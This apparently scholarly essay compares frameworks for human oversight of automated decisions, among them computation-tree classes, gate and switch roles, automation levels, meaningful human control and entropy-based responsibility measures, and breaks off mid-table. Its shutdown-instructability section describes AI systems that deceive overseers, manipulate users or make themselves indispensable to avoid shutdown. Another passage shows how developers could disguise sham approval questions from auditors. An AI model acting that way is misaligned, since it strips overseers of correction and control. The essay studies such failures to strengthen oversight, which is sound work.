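According to a summary of the ICLR version, Chiodo and colleagues have a rule that would settle such cases. They classify a design by the shortest path in its computation tree, which gives the least influence the person is certain to have. Under this rule, the stadium's system would be trivial monitoring. That label fairly describes what the design guarantees, but little else. A moderation service that refers one post in 1,000 to a person would get the same label as one that refers 999. It would be more informative to classify each case separately, since each input has its own tree anyway, and report how many fall into each class.

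Another model often chooses which cases go to the human. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* describes systems in which a "rejector" estimates whether the machine or a human expert is more likely to be correct and sends the case to that one. A badly fitted rejector can undermine the system, so the paper proposes letting it express uncertainty instead of only choosing whether to defer. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, study a program that labels a stream of items. For each item, it either calls a costly expert or guesses, and it never learns whether a guess was right. In both papers, the program decides when to use the expert's attention. That decision is a machine step, so it creates no fork in the computation tree.

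Majority voting doesn't fit either. Suppose three officials vote one after another, and the office pays a claim if at least two approve. Payment and refusal are both still possible after the first vote, so that query isn't real. The second vote is always real, because it settles the claim if it matches the first. The third is real only if the first two officials disagreed, so some runs have one real query and others have two. With 101 officials, the first 50 votes could never be real, although every vote counts equally. The paper's principle that a query is substantial insofar as it leads to a real one makes the early votes somewhat substantial, but doesn't specify how substantial.

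But overseers can make mistakes, which is a good reason to build systems in which single answers matter little. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) defines a computation with an oracle as robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. A developer who tried to make every answer affect the output would lose this protection against the overseer's mistakes.

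The classes also assume that the machine is deterministic, but many AI systems pick their outputs partly at random. Suppose a program grants a full award 99% of the time after the official answers yes and 1% of the time after a no, and otherwise grants a partial award. Both awards are possible after either answer, so the sets of possible awards are equal and the query isn't real, even though the answer almost decides the claim. One remedy is to treat the program's random number as part of the input. If the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and grants a full award when it is below 0.99 after a yes or below 0.01 after a no, the answer changes the award for 98% of possible numbers.

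People's answers can also be random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models human judgement as an oracle whose replies are independent random draws, even when the machine repeats a question. A machine can therefore get more information by repeating a question five times and taking the majority answer. Repeating it would add no information if the oracle were a fixed function.

### When stopping is an outcome

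Chiodo and colleagues leave out the stop symbol when they compare answers. This works well when stopping leaves the matter open, but stopping often decides the matter, as when the welfare office's clerks record stopped claims as refusals.

Suppose a bank's program proposes a loan, and an employee can press "Accept" or "Reject". If "Reject" is just a way to stop the program, the only possible output is the loan. There is no real query, and the design is trivial monitoring. If "Reject" produces the output "refused", the two answers lead to different sets:

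$$R(\text{accept}) = \{\text{loan}\}, \qquad R(\text{reject}) = \{\text{refused}\}.$$

Now the query is real and comes at the end, and its answer is the output, so the design is an endpoint action. The screen and buttons haven't changed, and an applicant the employee rejects gets no money in either case.

Two of the paper's case studies show how hard it is to apply the rule consistently. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, an alarm system sent a message to an employee, and the staff had to check the attic and decide whether to call the fire brigade. The paper classifies this as an endpoint action, but it classifies the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 as trivial monitoring, although the driver could brake or take the wheel. If not calling the fire brigade counts as an outcome, it is hard to see why braking shouldn't. A driver who takes the wheel can also steer, which allows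 many more results than a choice between calling and not calling. Taking the wheel is a stop in the sense that it ends the computer's control, but the car is still moving and the driver now determines where it goes.

A better rule would depend on what the organisation does after a stop. If it records a stopped application as a refusal, "refused" belongs among the possible outputs. If it passes the application to a senior employee who decides from scratch, that employee's options belong in the tree too. An off switch that only leaves the work undone would still not count, which preserves the reason for the original rule. Even then, delay can amount to a decision, since leaving a claim for emergency housing open for three months effectively refuses it.

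### Checking whether a query is real

Chiodo and colleagues say it is difficult to determine which class a system belongs to. It is in fact impossible in general, which follows from their definition and the halting problem, although they don't give this proof.

Take any program $i$, and build an oracle machine that works as follows:

1. The machine asks the person a yes-or-no question.
2. If the answer is no, it outputs 0.
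3. If the answer is yes, it asks the person for a whole number $n$ and runs program $i$, with its own number as input, for $n$ steps. It outputs 1 if program $i$ has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise.

This machine always finishes. If the person answers no, the output is always 0. If the person answers yes and program $i$ eventually stops, the output can also be 1, because the person can name a large enough $n$. If program $i$ runs forever, every $n$ gives 0. The yes-or-no question is therefore real exactly when program $i$ stops. A procedure that decided for every machine whether a given query is real would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

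The proof depends on a person who can name any number, however large. If a system has limits on its questions, answers and running time, an auditor can check it by trying every possible sequence of answers. With at most $q$ questions in a run and at most $a$ possible answers to each, there are at most $a^q$ paths for one input. The auditor runs the machine along each path and records the output, then works backwards from the ends of the paths to find the set of outputs that are possible after each answer. A query is real if two of its answers lead to different sets.

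The number of runs grows quickly. For 20 yes-or-no questions, the auditor needs up to 1,048,576 runs. At one second per run, that takes about 12 days on one computer, or 17 minutes on a thousand. Ten questions with five possible answers each would need nearly ten million runs. A single text box that accepts 100 characters from an alphabet of 27 symbols has $27^{100}$ possible entries, a number with 144 digits. These counts are for one claimant's file, and the results may not hold for the next.

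An auditor who can't try everything can replay a run with a different answer to its last question. If the output changes, that question gave the person some control over it. If the output doesn't change, an answer the auditor hasn't tried might still change it. The test doesn't work for earlier questions, because different later answers might still produce the original output. If the software makes random choices, the auditor also has to keep them the same in both runs, or the output may change for reasons unrelated to the person.

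### Sham queries

Trying every path exposes a sham question when the machine discards the answer, because the possible outputs are then the same after every reply. A developer can hide the sham by letting the answer change something minor, such as the wording of the letter to the claimant. If the wording is treated as part of the output, the question counts as real. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences matter before comparing outputs, and might consider only the amount of the award.

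A question can pass the test even if the machine could answer it itself, as with "What is 1+1?" To find such questions, an auditor could replace the person with a simple program and see how often the results change. If the results never change over thousands of past cases, the person was probably unnecessary. This doesn't prove that the person was there for show, because the office may have wanted human judgement for an unusual case that hasn't come up yet.

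Inverted answers also pass, because the queries are still real. An auditor can detect the inversion only by comparing the results with what the question led the official to expect. The developer would have to state in advance what each answer should do, so that the auditor could check the software against that statement.

Counting real queries also makes it easy to move a system up a class. Suppose a developer replaces the menu of three awards with two questions. The program first asks the official which award to rule out, then which of the other two to pay. Both queries are real because the first answer determines which pair of awards remains and the second determines which one the office pays. Every run that reaches an award now has two real queries, so the endpoint action now counts as an involved interaction. Yet the official can still choose from only the same three awards and knows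 nothing more about how the machine scored them.

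## Is a person who must approve every decision in control?

Suppose the housing office pays no claim until an official presses "Confirm" on its confirmation screen. Chiodo and colleagues class this mandatory sign-off as trivial monitoring, their weakest class, which they match to the label "on the loop". Baum and Laux instead put the official "in the loop", because no award can take effect without the official's confirmation.

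Both descriptions of the screen are accurate. Counting real queries shows which results the official can bring about, while Baum and Laux consider what happens if the official does nothing.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux replace the image of a loop with a causal test. A human is *in the loop*, which they call being a gate, if the decision process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A human is *on the loop*, or a switch, if the process produces decisions by default but the human can prevent, change or override them. The default is whatever happens when nobody outside the process intervenes.

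An award shown on a screen is not an effective decision until the office pays it. An official who must approve the award before payment is therefore a gate, even if the approval is a routine click. If the office instead pays after an hour unless the official objects, the official is a switch.

Baum and Laux list several things a switch can act on besides the decision itself, including the software, the person in the loop, that person's tools and the organisation around them. For example, a supervisor who notices that an official approves every claim within two seconds could retrain the official. This would put the supervisor on the loop, even if they never handled a claim.

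These roles describe a person's place in the whole process, and Baum and Laux add a role that depends on the individual outcome. Suppose an official with an hour to object changes three awards out of 100. The official is on the loop of the process but in the loop of those three outcomes, which would not have happened without the official. They played no causal part in the other 97, even if they read every file and rightly left the award unchanged. Baum and Laux accept this but point out that watching without intervening still has value, because the official would have caught a faulty award.

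An official who must sign off on every decision is causally necessary for all 100 outcomes, including any they approved without reading. Being necessary for an outcome is therefore a poor measure of how much thought someone put into it.

Read literally, the two definitions leave out systems that consult a person only in some cases, like the stadium's weapons scanner. The staff are not a gate for the whole process, since most visitors get in without them. They are also not a switch, because the process stops and waits for them whenever the scanner flags someone. Baum and Laux say the category depends on how one divides the process. In their example, a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route has a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing. The stadium would likewise need separate labels for flagged and unflagged visitors.

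If any of 20 officials in a large office can approve a claim, no particular official is needed to approve it, so none is in the loop as an individual. The definition therefore works only if "the human" means whoever fills the role.

### What mandatory sign-off guarantees

The reduction-based classes cannot separate a gate from a switch because an oracle always answers. The computation tree therefore has no branch for an official who is ill or busy. Adding that branch shows the difference between mandatory sign-off and a veto with a time limit:

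| Official's response | Mandatory sign-off | Timed veto |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Partial award | Partial award |
| Objects | No award | No award |
| Does not respond | No award | Partial award |

Neither design contains a real query, because a partial award is the only award anyone can bring about. This assumes that the office leaves a stopped claim undecided rather than recording it as a refusal. The two designs differ only in the last row.

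What happens to claims the official has not read can matter a great deal. Suppose 100 claims arrive in a day, the machine gets ten of them wrong, and the official has time to read 60. Assume the errors are spread evenly and the official catches every error in the files they read. With mandatory sign-off, no wrong award goes out, but 40 claims remain undecided that day. With a timed veto, the 40 unread awards go out, and about four of them are wrong.

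But the official may be under pressure to clear the queue. If they approve the last 40 claims without reading them, the same four wrong awards go out as with the veto. Requiring approval guarantees that someone clicks "approve" before an award goes out, but it helps only if the official is willing to let claims pile up.

Baum and Laux's distinction does not depend on how many results the person can choose from. The confirmation screen, the menu of three awards and the interview are all gates, but the official can bring about only one award with the confirmation screen and any of three with the others. A switch can also give a person more power than a gate. For example, a supervisor might have an hour to replace the machine's award with either of the other two. The office pays the machine's award if the supervisor does nothing, so the supervisor is only on the loop. But Chiodo and colleagues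 count uninvited interventions as human input, so the supervisor has a real query, while the official who must approve every claim on the confirmation screen does not.

### The ten levels of automation

Engineers have long ranked automated systems by how much they leave to the person. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a scale with ten levels in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the idea separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For choosing an action, the levels run roughly as follows:

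1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts by itself and then informs the person.
8. It informs the person only on request.
9. It informs the person only if its program calls for that.
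10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Baum and Laux argue that the scale hides a break between levels 5 and 6. The scale treats the move from approval to veto as one more step, but after that move the system no longer waits for the person's approval and acts unless the person stops it.

The classes based on reductions divide the levels at a different point. At levels 2 and 3 the person chooses among several results, which is an endpoint action, while at levels 5 and 6 the person can only approve or stop a single result. Level 4 is borderline. Chiodo and colleagues class the planner that shows a single route as trivial monitoring, but the driver can ignore that route and reach the same place another way. If driving another way counts as part of the process, the driver has a choice of results.

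The scale also makes a distinction that both newer schemes lack. A program that shows a tenant all 50 vacant flats is at level 2, and one that shows a shortlist of three is at level 3. In the newer schemes, both are endpoint actions and both make the tenant a gate, although the second program has ruled out 47 flats before the tenant sees any.

Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out after the computer acts. This information comes too late to change that action, but it affects whether anyone can correct the system before the next one.

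### Acting before or after the decision

Baum and Laux distinguish three times when a person on the loop can act. In the *synchronous* mode, the person can intervene before an individual decision takes effect. Even a weekly review is synchronous if the office holds back all awards until then. In the *asynchronous* mode, the person reviews decisions that have already taken effect, for example by reading the week's logs, and changes how the system will handle later cases. In the *anticipatory* mode, the person sets limits or permissions before the system runs.

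Only a synchronous overseer can become necessary for an individual outcome. The other two kinds of overseer influence the process that produces outcomes. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, though a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Every design choice limits what a system will do later, so anticipatory control has to be distinguished from design. Baum and Laux count a choice as anticipatory control only if it concerns a live process in a particular setting and someone can revise it after seeing how the system behaves. A housing manager who sets the minimum score for the menu and reconsiders it each month would qualify, but a programmer who fixed the score permanently would be designing the system.

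That manager may have more control than any official. In the back injury example, a minimum score of 0.5 left only one award on the menu, and the same setting applies to every claim. Yet the computation tree for a single claim has no fork for the manager, because the setting is already part of the machine when the claim arrives. The label "in command" would suit the manager, but Chiodo and colleagues do not use it for any of their classes. One could draw a larger tree that starts with the manager's choice, and that choice would then be a real query.

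Baum and Laux suggest that a person may still be able to set limits in advance for AI agents that act too quickly, too opaquely or in too many places for anyone to review each action. But those limits can reflect only what the person foresaw, plus whatever they have learned since the last revision.

### Whether the overseer's judgment is independent

Two people in the same causal position may differ in how they reach their judgment, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension. Human and machine are *complementary* if the human could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent means. They are *hybrid* if the human's judgment could not have had the same content without the machine's way of representing the situation. Either kind can occur in or on the loop:

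- A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the facts of the case is in the loop and complementary.
- A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display is in the loop and hybrid.
- An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard is on the loop and complementary.
- A clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care, and whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the system's predictions, is on the loop and hybrid.

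The clinician's position is precarious, as Baum and Laux point out, because checking a system requires some judgment that does not come from it.

The machine can still influence a person whose role is complementary. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same example of a judge to illustrate anchoring: a high risk score draws attention to the facts that fit it and makes a harsh assessment more likely. Baum, who also worked on that paper, counts the judge as complementary because the judge *could* have reached the same view alone. For oversight, it probably matters more whether a particular judge *would* have done so. One remedy that Sterz and colleagues discuss is to withhold the machine's output until the person has made up their own mind.

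Baum and Laux also argue that oversight proper belongs on the loop. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. They infer that an overseer, as such, is not a necessary link in the decision. On this view, an official who must approve every claim is part of the decision process, and giving approval does not by itself make them an overseer. Baum and Laux apply the same reasoning to European statutes that call for human involvement.

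The inference depends on what "intervene" means. A trained official who reads each file and refuses bad awards seems to fit the definition word for word, even though no award can go out without the official's approval. The official fails to count as an overseer only if intervening means acting from outside the process, which Baum and Laux take to be part of the concept of oversight. Baum and Laux allow that one person can both take part in a process and oversee it, but they warn that someone who has to keep a process running is badly placed to question it.

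Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build this separation into the organisation. The *task layer* contains the AI system and the people who use it, such as radiologists who interpret scans with the help of software. The *oversight layer* contains the people who monitor that work, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into real-time correction of single outputs, systemic review of how the AI performs over many cases, and checks on compliance with rules and contracts. If the office can't spare a second person for each claim, someone doing systemic review could still notice that an official had approved 2,000 claims in a row.

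Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". An auditor who can see the approvals but cannot change anything would be in the same position, so moving a person onto the loop doesn't by itself give them control.

### Responding to human reasons

Philosophers have developed an account of control that depends less on the person's place in the causal chain. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets on their own. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wanted to give the term a definite meaning that engineers could design for. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if the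 mechanism that produces them responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under the influence of a powerful drug may cause an accident without having this kind of control.

The first of their two conditions is *tracking*. The whole system, including its people and its software, must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. A system tracks a reason only if it would have acted differently had the reason been different, so correct results are not enough. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by checking for snow in the background. It classified its pictures correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

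The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that they are morally responsible for its effects. This understanding may come before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that being in the loop is not enough for control. Their example is a person whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". An official who confirms every award in this way adds nothing to tracking, because the awards respond only to the reasons the machine takes into account.

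Control doesn't require a person in the loop either. The reasons may be those of lawmakers or designers, so a fully automatic system could meet both conditions if it applied the housing rules properly and its designers understood it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this view of control with classic control theory in engineering, which focuses on the causal link between a controller and what it controls.

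This makes the account useful for identifying approval steps that give a person no real control, but hard to apply. Somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant, and people may disagree. An official who thinks the rules are unfair, for example, has a moral reason that the legislature may not share. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can meet the conditions for meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

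Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the further difficulty that the relevant reasons may not favour a single course of action, even after someone has weighed them all. Suppose the reasons for a full and a partial housing award are evenly matched. A machine that displays only "partial" then settles the matter in a way the reasons did not require, and the official who confirms the award may never learn that a full award was equally justified. A menu showing both options would at least leave that choice to a person.

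### What an overseer needs

Tracking and tracing concern the system as a whole. Sterz and colleagues, whose fields include law, psychology and computer science, start from the individual overseer instead. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and call a person effective at it if and only if the person has four things:

- *Causal power*: they can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects.
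- *Epistemic access*: they know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: they can decide on any available course of action and follow through.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to do the job properly.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together make a person morally responsible. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the context.

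Causal power is the condition closest to a real query. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does. A question whose answer the machine discards is also a pseudo-option, and the computation tree offers an exact way to detect it. But Sterz and colleagues count a working stop button as causal power, and they think it may be all a person needs to oversee a factory robot. Chiodo and colleagues leave stopping out when they look for real queries, so trivial monitoring can be effective oversight.

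The other conditions depend on facts that a computation tree does not contain. An official may be able to choose among three awards but have no time to read the file. Another may have to check for unfairness while also being a manager whose performance depends on quick decisions, and this conflict of roles can undermine fitting intentions. Time pressure can even remove causal power, if the option to object disappears before anyone could use it.

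The conditions can also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those with one. Participants reported only their feelings, but the results suggest that a design with few options may also reduce the overseer's understanding of the situation.

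### When stopping is good enough

A stop button protects a factory worker because a stationary robot arm is harmless, but stopping a housing claim leaves someone without money. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a formal definition of control that accounts for this difference. Carey and Everitt wrote it for future AI systems that might resist being switched off, but it also applies to an ordinary approval screen.

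In their model, the machine first acts, which may affect what the human sees and wants. The human then either requests shutdown ($H=0$) or doesn't, and the machine either shuts down ($S=0$) or continues. $U$ is the value of the result to the human, with zero as a neutral level. The machine's policy $\pi$, its rule for acting, is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

The first is *obedience*. If the human requests shutdown, the machine shuts down with certainty:

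$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

The "do" means that the condition covers a request made for any reason, including one that the human would not normally make.

The second is *vigilance*. The human must request shutdown whenever, given the information $i$ available to them, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping:

$$E^{\pi}[U \mid i] < E^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid i] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0.$$

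Here $U_{S=0}$ is the value the result would have if the machine shut down. The machine's policy must ensure that the human is vigilant, so the machine cannot avoid shutdown by deceiving them.

The third is *caution*. Shutting down must not leave the human worse off than the neutral level, on average:

$$E^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0.$$

Carey and Everitt prove that these conditions guarantee a non-negative expected value. A vigilant human requests a stop whenever stopping looks better, and an obedient machine complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The expected value is therefore at least as high as that of always stopping, which is zero or more under the caution condition.

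Applied to mandatory sign-off, the definition gives some surprising results. Suppose a right award is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −3, and an undecided claim is worth 0. The machine is right 95% of the time, and the screen shows the official nothing that would help to identify the errors. Approving a claim then has an expected value of

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-3) = 0.80.$$

Approving is better on average than stopping, so an official who approves everything counts as vigilant. If the screen made every error visible, the same official would no longer count as vigilant, because they could raise the average to 0.95 by stopping only the wrong awards. The guarantee covers the average result given what the official knows, so a developer can make vigilance easy by showing the official very little.

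Now suppose that the claimant loses their home if a claim is left undecided, and that this outcome is worth −4. An official who can see that an award is wrong should still approve it, because a wrong award, at −3, is better than no decision. The machine would obey a request to stop and the official is vigilant, but the design fails the condition of caution. Carey and Everitt included this condition to exclude machines that avoid shutdown by making themselves indispensable. An office can create the same problem by having no other way to decide a claim.

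Requiring obedience also rules out a program that reverses the official's answers, which the reduction-based classes allow. A system can produce good results even when the human is not in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user requests. Because it infers what the user really wants, it can still be what they call *shutdown aligned*, meaning that it shuts down whenever it should, with or without a request. But if the user came to care about being obeyed, the same chatbot would produce a value of −1, whereas shutting down would give 0.

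Carey and Everitt make this precise with a theorem about people whose values and behavior change but who stay as vigilant as before. Such a person is sure to be at least as well off as with a shutdown, whatever the change, if and only if the machine is obedient and ensures vigilance. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a simpler definition of shutdown and acknowledges that this definition lets a system resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision, provided it shuts down later.

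The definition covers only a single instruction to stop, not a choice among awards. It is also hard to check, because vigilance and caution both depend on what the human truly values. Carey and Everitt note that a developer with a full description of those values could simply build a machine to pursue them. Shutdown instructability depends on both the particular machine and the particular human, whereas the class of a computation tree is the same for any human.

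### Five designs compared

The table applies the schemes to five ways of deciding a housing claim. The first three rows classify the designs. The other rows describe what each design makes possible, because the conditions they cover also depend on the people involved.

| Scheme | Mandatory sign-off | Timed veto | Menu | Dialogue | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiodo and colleagues: class | Trivial monitoring | Trivial monitoring | Endpoint action | Involved interaction | None, as the run contains no query |
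| Baum and Laux: causal role | In the loop | On the loop, synchronous | In the loop | In the loop | On the loop, anticipatory |
| Parasuraman and colleagues: level for choosing the award | 5 | 6 | 2 or 3 | High, but low for analysing the file | 7 to 10 |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: response to a reason the machine missed | Official can refuse | Official can object in time | Official can pick another award | Official can respond if a question covers it | None until someone revises the limits |
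| Sterz and colleagues: causal power over awards | Block one | Block one in time | Choose one | Influence one through findings | Rule some out for all claims |
| Carey and Everitt: obedience | No approval, no award | Every veto must work | Covers only the stop option | Covers only the stop option | No request to obey during the run |

The dialogue has no single level of automation because the official and the machine do different jobs. The official analyses the file by deciding whether the injury rules out work, and the machine then chooses the award. The four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues describe this division of work better than a count of real queries does. The count would be the same if the machine analysed the file and the official chose the award in two steps.

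The dialogue also keeps the official in the loop only if the machine waits for answers. Suppose the program fills in "no" whenever the official takes longer than a minute. The official can still give the same answers with the same effects, but the process now finishes even if the official never answers.

Offices can combine these designs. A manager might let the machine pay awards of up to £500 by itself and require sign-off for anything larger. The official is then a gate for the larger awards and has no part in the smaller ones. If the manager raises the limit to £5,000, the official's screen, class and causal role stay the same, but most claims may never reach the official.

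## How much do people in these roles change outcomes?

The computation tree for a housing claim shows how much an official could change the outcome, but not how much they do. An official who can only stop awards, but reads every file and stops the bad ones, changes more outcomes than one who can choose from a menu of awards but always clicks the highest-scoring one. Measuring officials' actual influence requires experiments or records of their decisions.

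### The human's share of the uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to quantify how much a person influences outcomes. They use "responsibility" to mean a person's causal share in what happens, which can differ from the person's duties or legal liability.

The model uses *entropy*, a measure from information theory of how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. If a result $Z$ takes each value $z$ with probability $p(z)$, its entropy in bits is

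$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

A yes-or-no decision has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one answer is certain. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains, on average, after learning $Y$.

Let $Z$ be the action that finally takes place and $Y$ everything the machine contributed, including its data, its analysis and its recommendation. The human's share is

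$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}.$$

The share is 0 if the machine's contribution $Y$ fully determines the result, because no uncertainty remains once $Y$ is known, and 1 if the result is independent of the machine. Douer and Meyer assume that the system has no other source of noise, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the human.

The main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator, who also has some information of their own. Here $Y$ reduces to the machine's classification. The operator in the model is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the machine is. The operator's share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good.

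In this model, a rational operator who has a worse view of the target than the machine should mostly follow the machine, so a low share isn't a sign of laziness. The share rises if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse, because the operator then has a good reason to depart from the advice of a more accurate machine. When the machine is three times as good as the operator, a large disagreement raises the share from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%.

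Douer and Meyer also find that an operator who must authorise each shot and one who can only veto it may have the same share in determining the outcome if time plays no role, because information flows the same way in both designs. Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch makes no difference to this measure, although it matters a great deal when the operator doesn't respond.

### What a 5% reversal rate amounts to

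Suppose a program recommends paying or refusing housing claims, each half of the time, and the official reverses 5% of the recommendations of each kind. Payments and refusals still make up half of the final decisions each, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision correctly 95% of the time, which leaves

$$H(Z \mid Y) = -0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

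The official's share is therefore about 0.29. If they reversed only 1% of recommendations, it would be about 0.08.

The official's share is 29%, even though they change only one decision in 20, because entropy gives more weight to surprising events. A reversal with a probability of 5% counts for $-\log_2 0.05$, or about 4.3 bits, while each agreement counts for 0.07 bits. The share measures how hard the official is to predict, not the fraction of outcomes they change.

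*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) describes a similar problem in another field, where a score estimates how much a person contributed to a text written with AI. The score gives more weight to improbable content, so it overrates rare strings of text that a writer could have copied.

The more serious flaw is that random behaviour also raises the share, because it is hard to predict. One official might read every file and reverse the 5% of recommendations that are wrong. Another might roll a 20-sided die for each claim and reverse the recommendation whenever it shows a 1. Both would get a share of 0.29. In Douer and Meyer's theoretical model the human is rational, so their share reflects useful information. A real official's share may not reflect useful information, because fatigue and mistakes also raise it.

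An official who reversed every recommendation would get a share of 0, the same as an official who approved every one, because in both cases the recommendation would predict each decision perfectly.

### A share of 46% that made results worse

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students in a simulated quality-control job. The students accepted or rejected factory items, which appeared on a screen as rectangles. Defective items made up 40% of the total and tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green square showed how an automated classifier had judged each item.

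Half of the students saw rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and the other half saw rectangles with a lot of overlap. Everyone worked with two classifiers, one right about 87% of the time and the other about 69%. They judged 100 items with each, the first 50 as practice. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

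The table compares the share that an ideal decision-maker would have had with the average share the students actually had.

| Student's task | Classifier | Ideal share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | 87% accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | 69% accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | 87% accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except in the second row. Students with the hard task and the good classifier had almost four times the ideal share, because they overestimated their own ability compared with the classifier's. With the classifier's help, they scored 2.0 on the scale Douer and Meyer used to measure how well good items were separated from defective ones, while the classifier alone scored 2.3. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the colour of the square.

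The students had plenty of influence, and it made the results worse. An organisation that used the 46% as evidence of meaningful human control would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The task was very artificial, though. A student judging rectangles has no background knowledge that the classifier lacks, whereas a welfare official often does.

The students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with the hard task gave themselves an average of 4.3 with the poor classifier and 2.5 with the good one, so they noticed that they contributed less with the good one. But statistical analysis suggested that their ratings depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had actually contributed. Overseers' own estimates of their influence are therefore an imperfect substitute for measuring it.

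### Judging a single decision

Measuring entropy requires many decisions, but an inquiry after an accident often concerns only one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) discusses the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through unauthorised trading after failing to act on a warning from its internal systems. Senior managers resigned. Whether they should have resigned depends partly on how reasonable it was to ignore the warning, given that many such systems often give false alarms.

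For this purpose the paper adds a measure of how reasonable an action was. Let $U(x)$ be the expected value of action $x$ given what the person knew, and let $x^*$ be the action with the highest expected value. The score is

$$\mathrm{Rsnble}(x) = e^{\,U(x)-U(x^*)},$$

which is 1 for the best action and approaches 0 as the action gets worse.

This score separates informed reversals from random ones. In the sign-off example, a right award is worth 1, a wrong one −3 and an undecided claim 0, and the machine is right 95% of the time. Approving an award without further information has an expected value of 0.80, so an official who stops one at random scores $e^{-0.80}$, about 0.45. If the official can see that the award is wrong, stopping it scores 1 and approving it scores $e^{-3}$, about 0.05.

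The scores depend on the units, however. Multiplying all the values by ten would not change the ranking of the outcomes or the ratios between them, but the random stop would then score $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. Scores can be compared only between decisions that use the same scale of values.

The 2023 paper also interprets a share of 0 as meaning that the outcomes would have been the same without the human. That is true of an official who approves everything, but not in general. In the full formula, $Y$ includes all the data the machine has collected. Suppose an official reads the same file as the machine and fixes every mistake by applying the housing rules correctly. Anyone with the file could predict the official's decisions, so the share is 0, even though every corrected decision would have been wrong without the official.

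### The replacement test

A more direct measure is to replace the person. An auditor takes a set of past cases, reruns them with the human's answer fixed at "approve", and counts how many outcomes change. If $f$ is the official's answer function and $a$ is one that always approves, this is the number of cases $x$ for which

$$T^f(x) \neq T^a(x).$$

The auditor then counts how many of these outcomes were better because of the official and how many were worse.

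Suppose the program decides 1,000 claims, half of each kind, and gets 5% of each kind wrong, or 50 in total. Four officials with different habits would get the following results. The figures for the official who rolls a die are averages.

| Official | Share of uncertainty | Outcomes changed | For the better | For the worse | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
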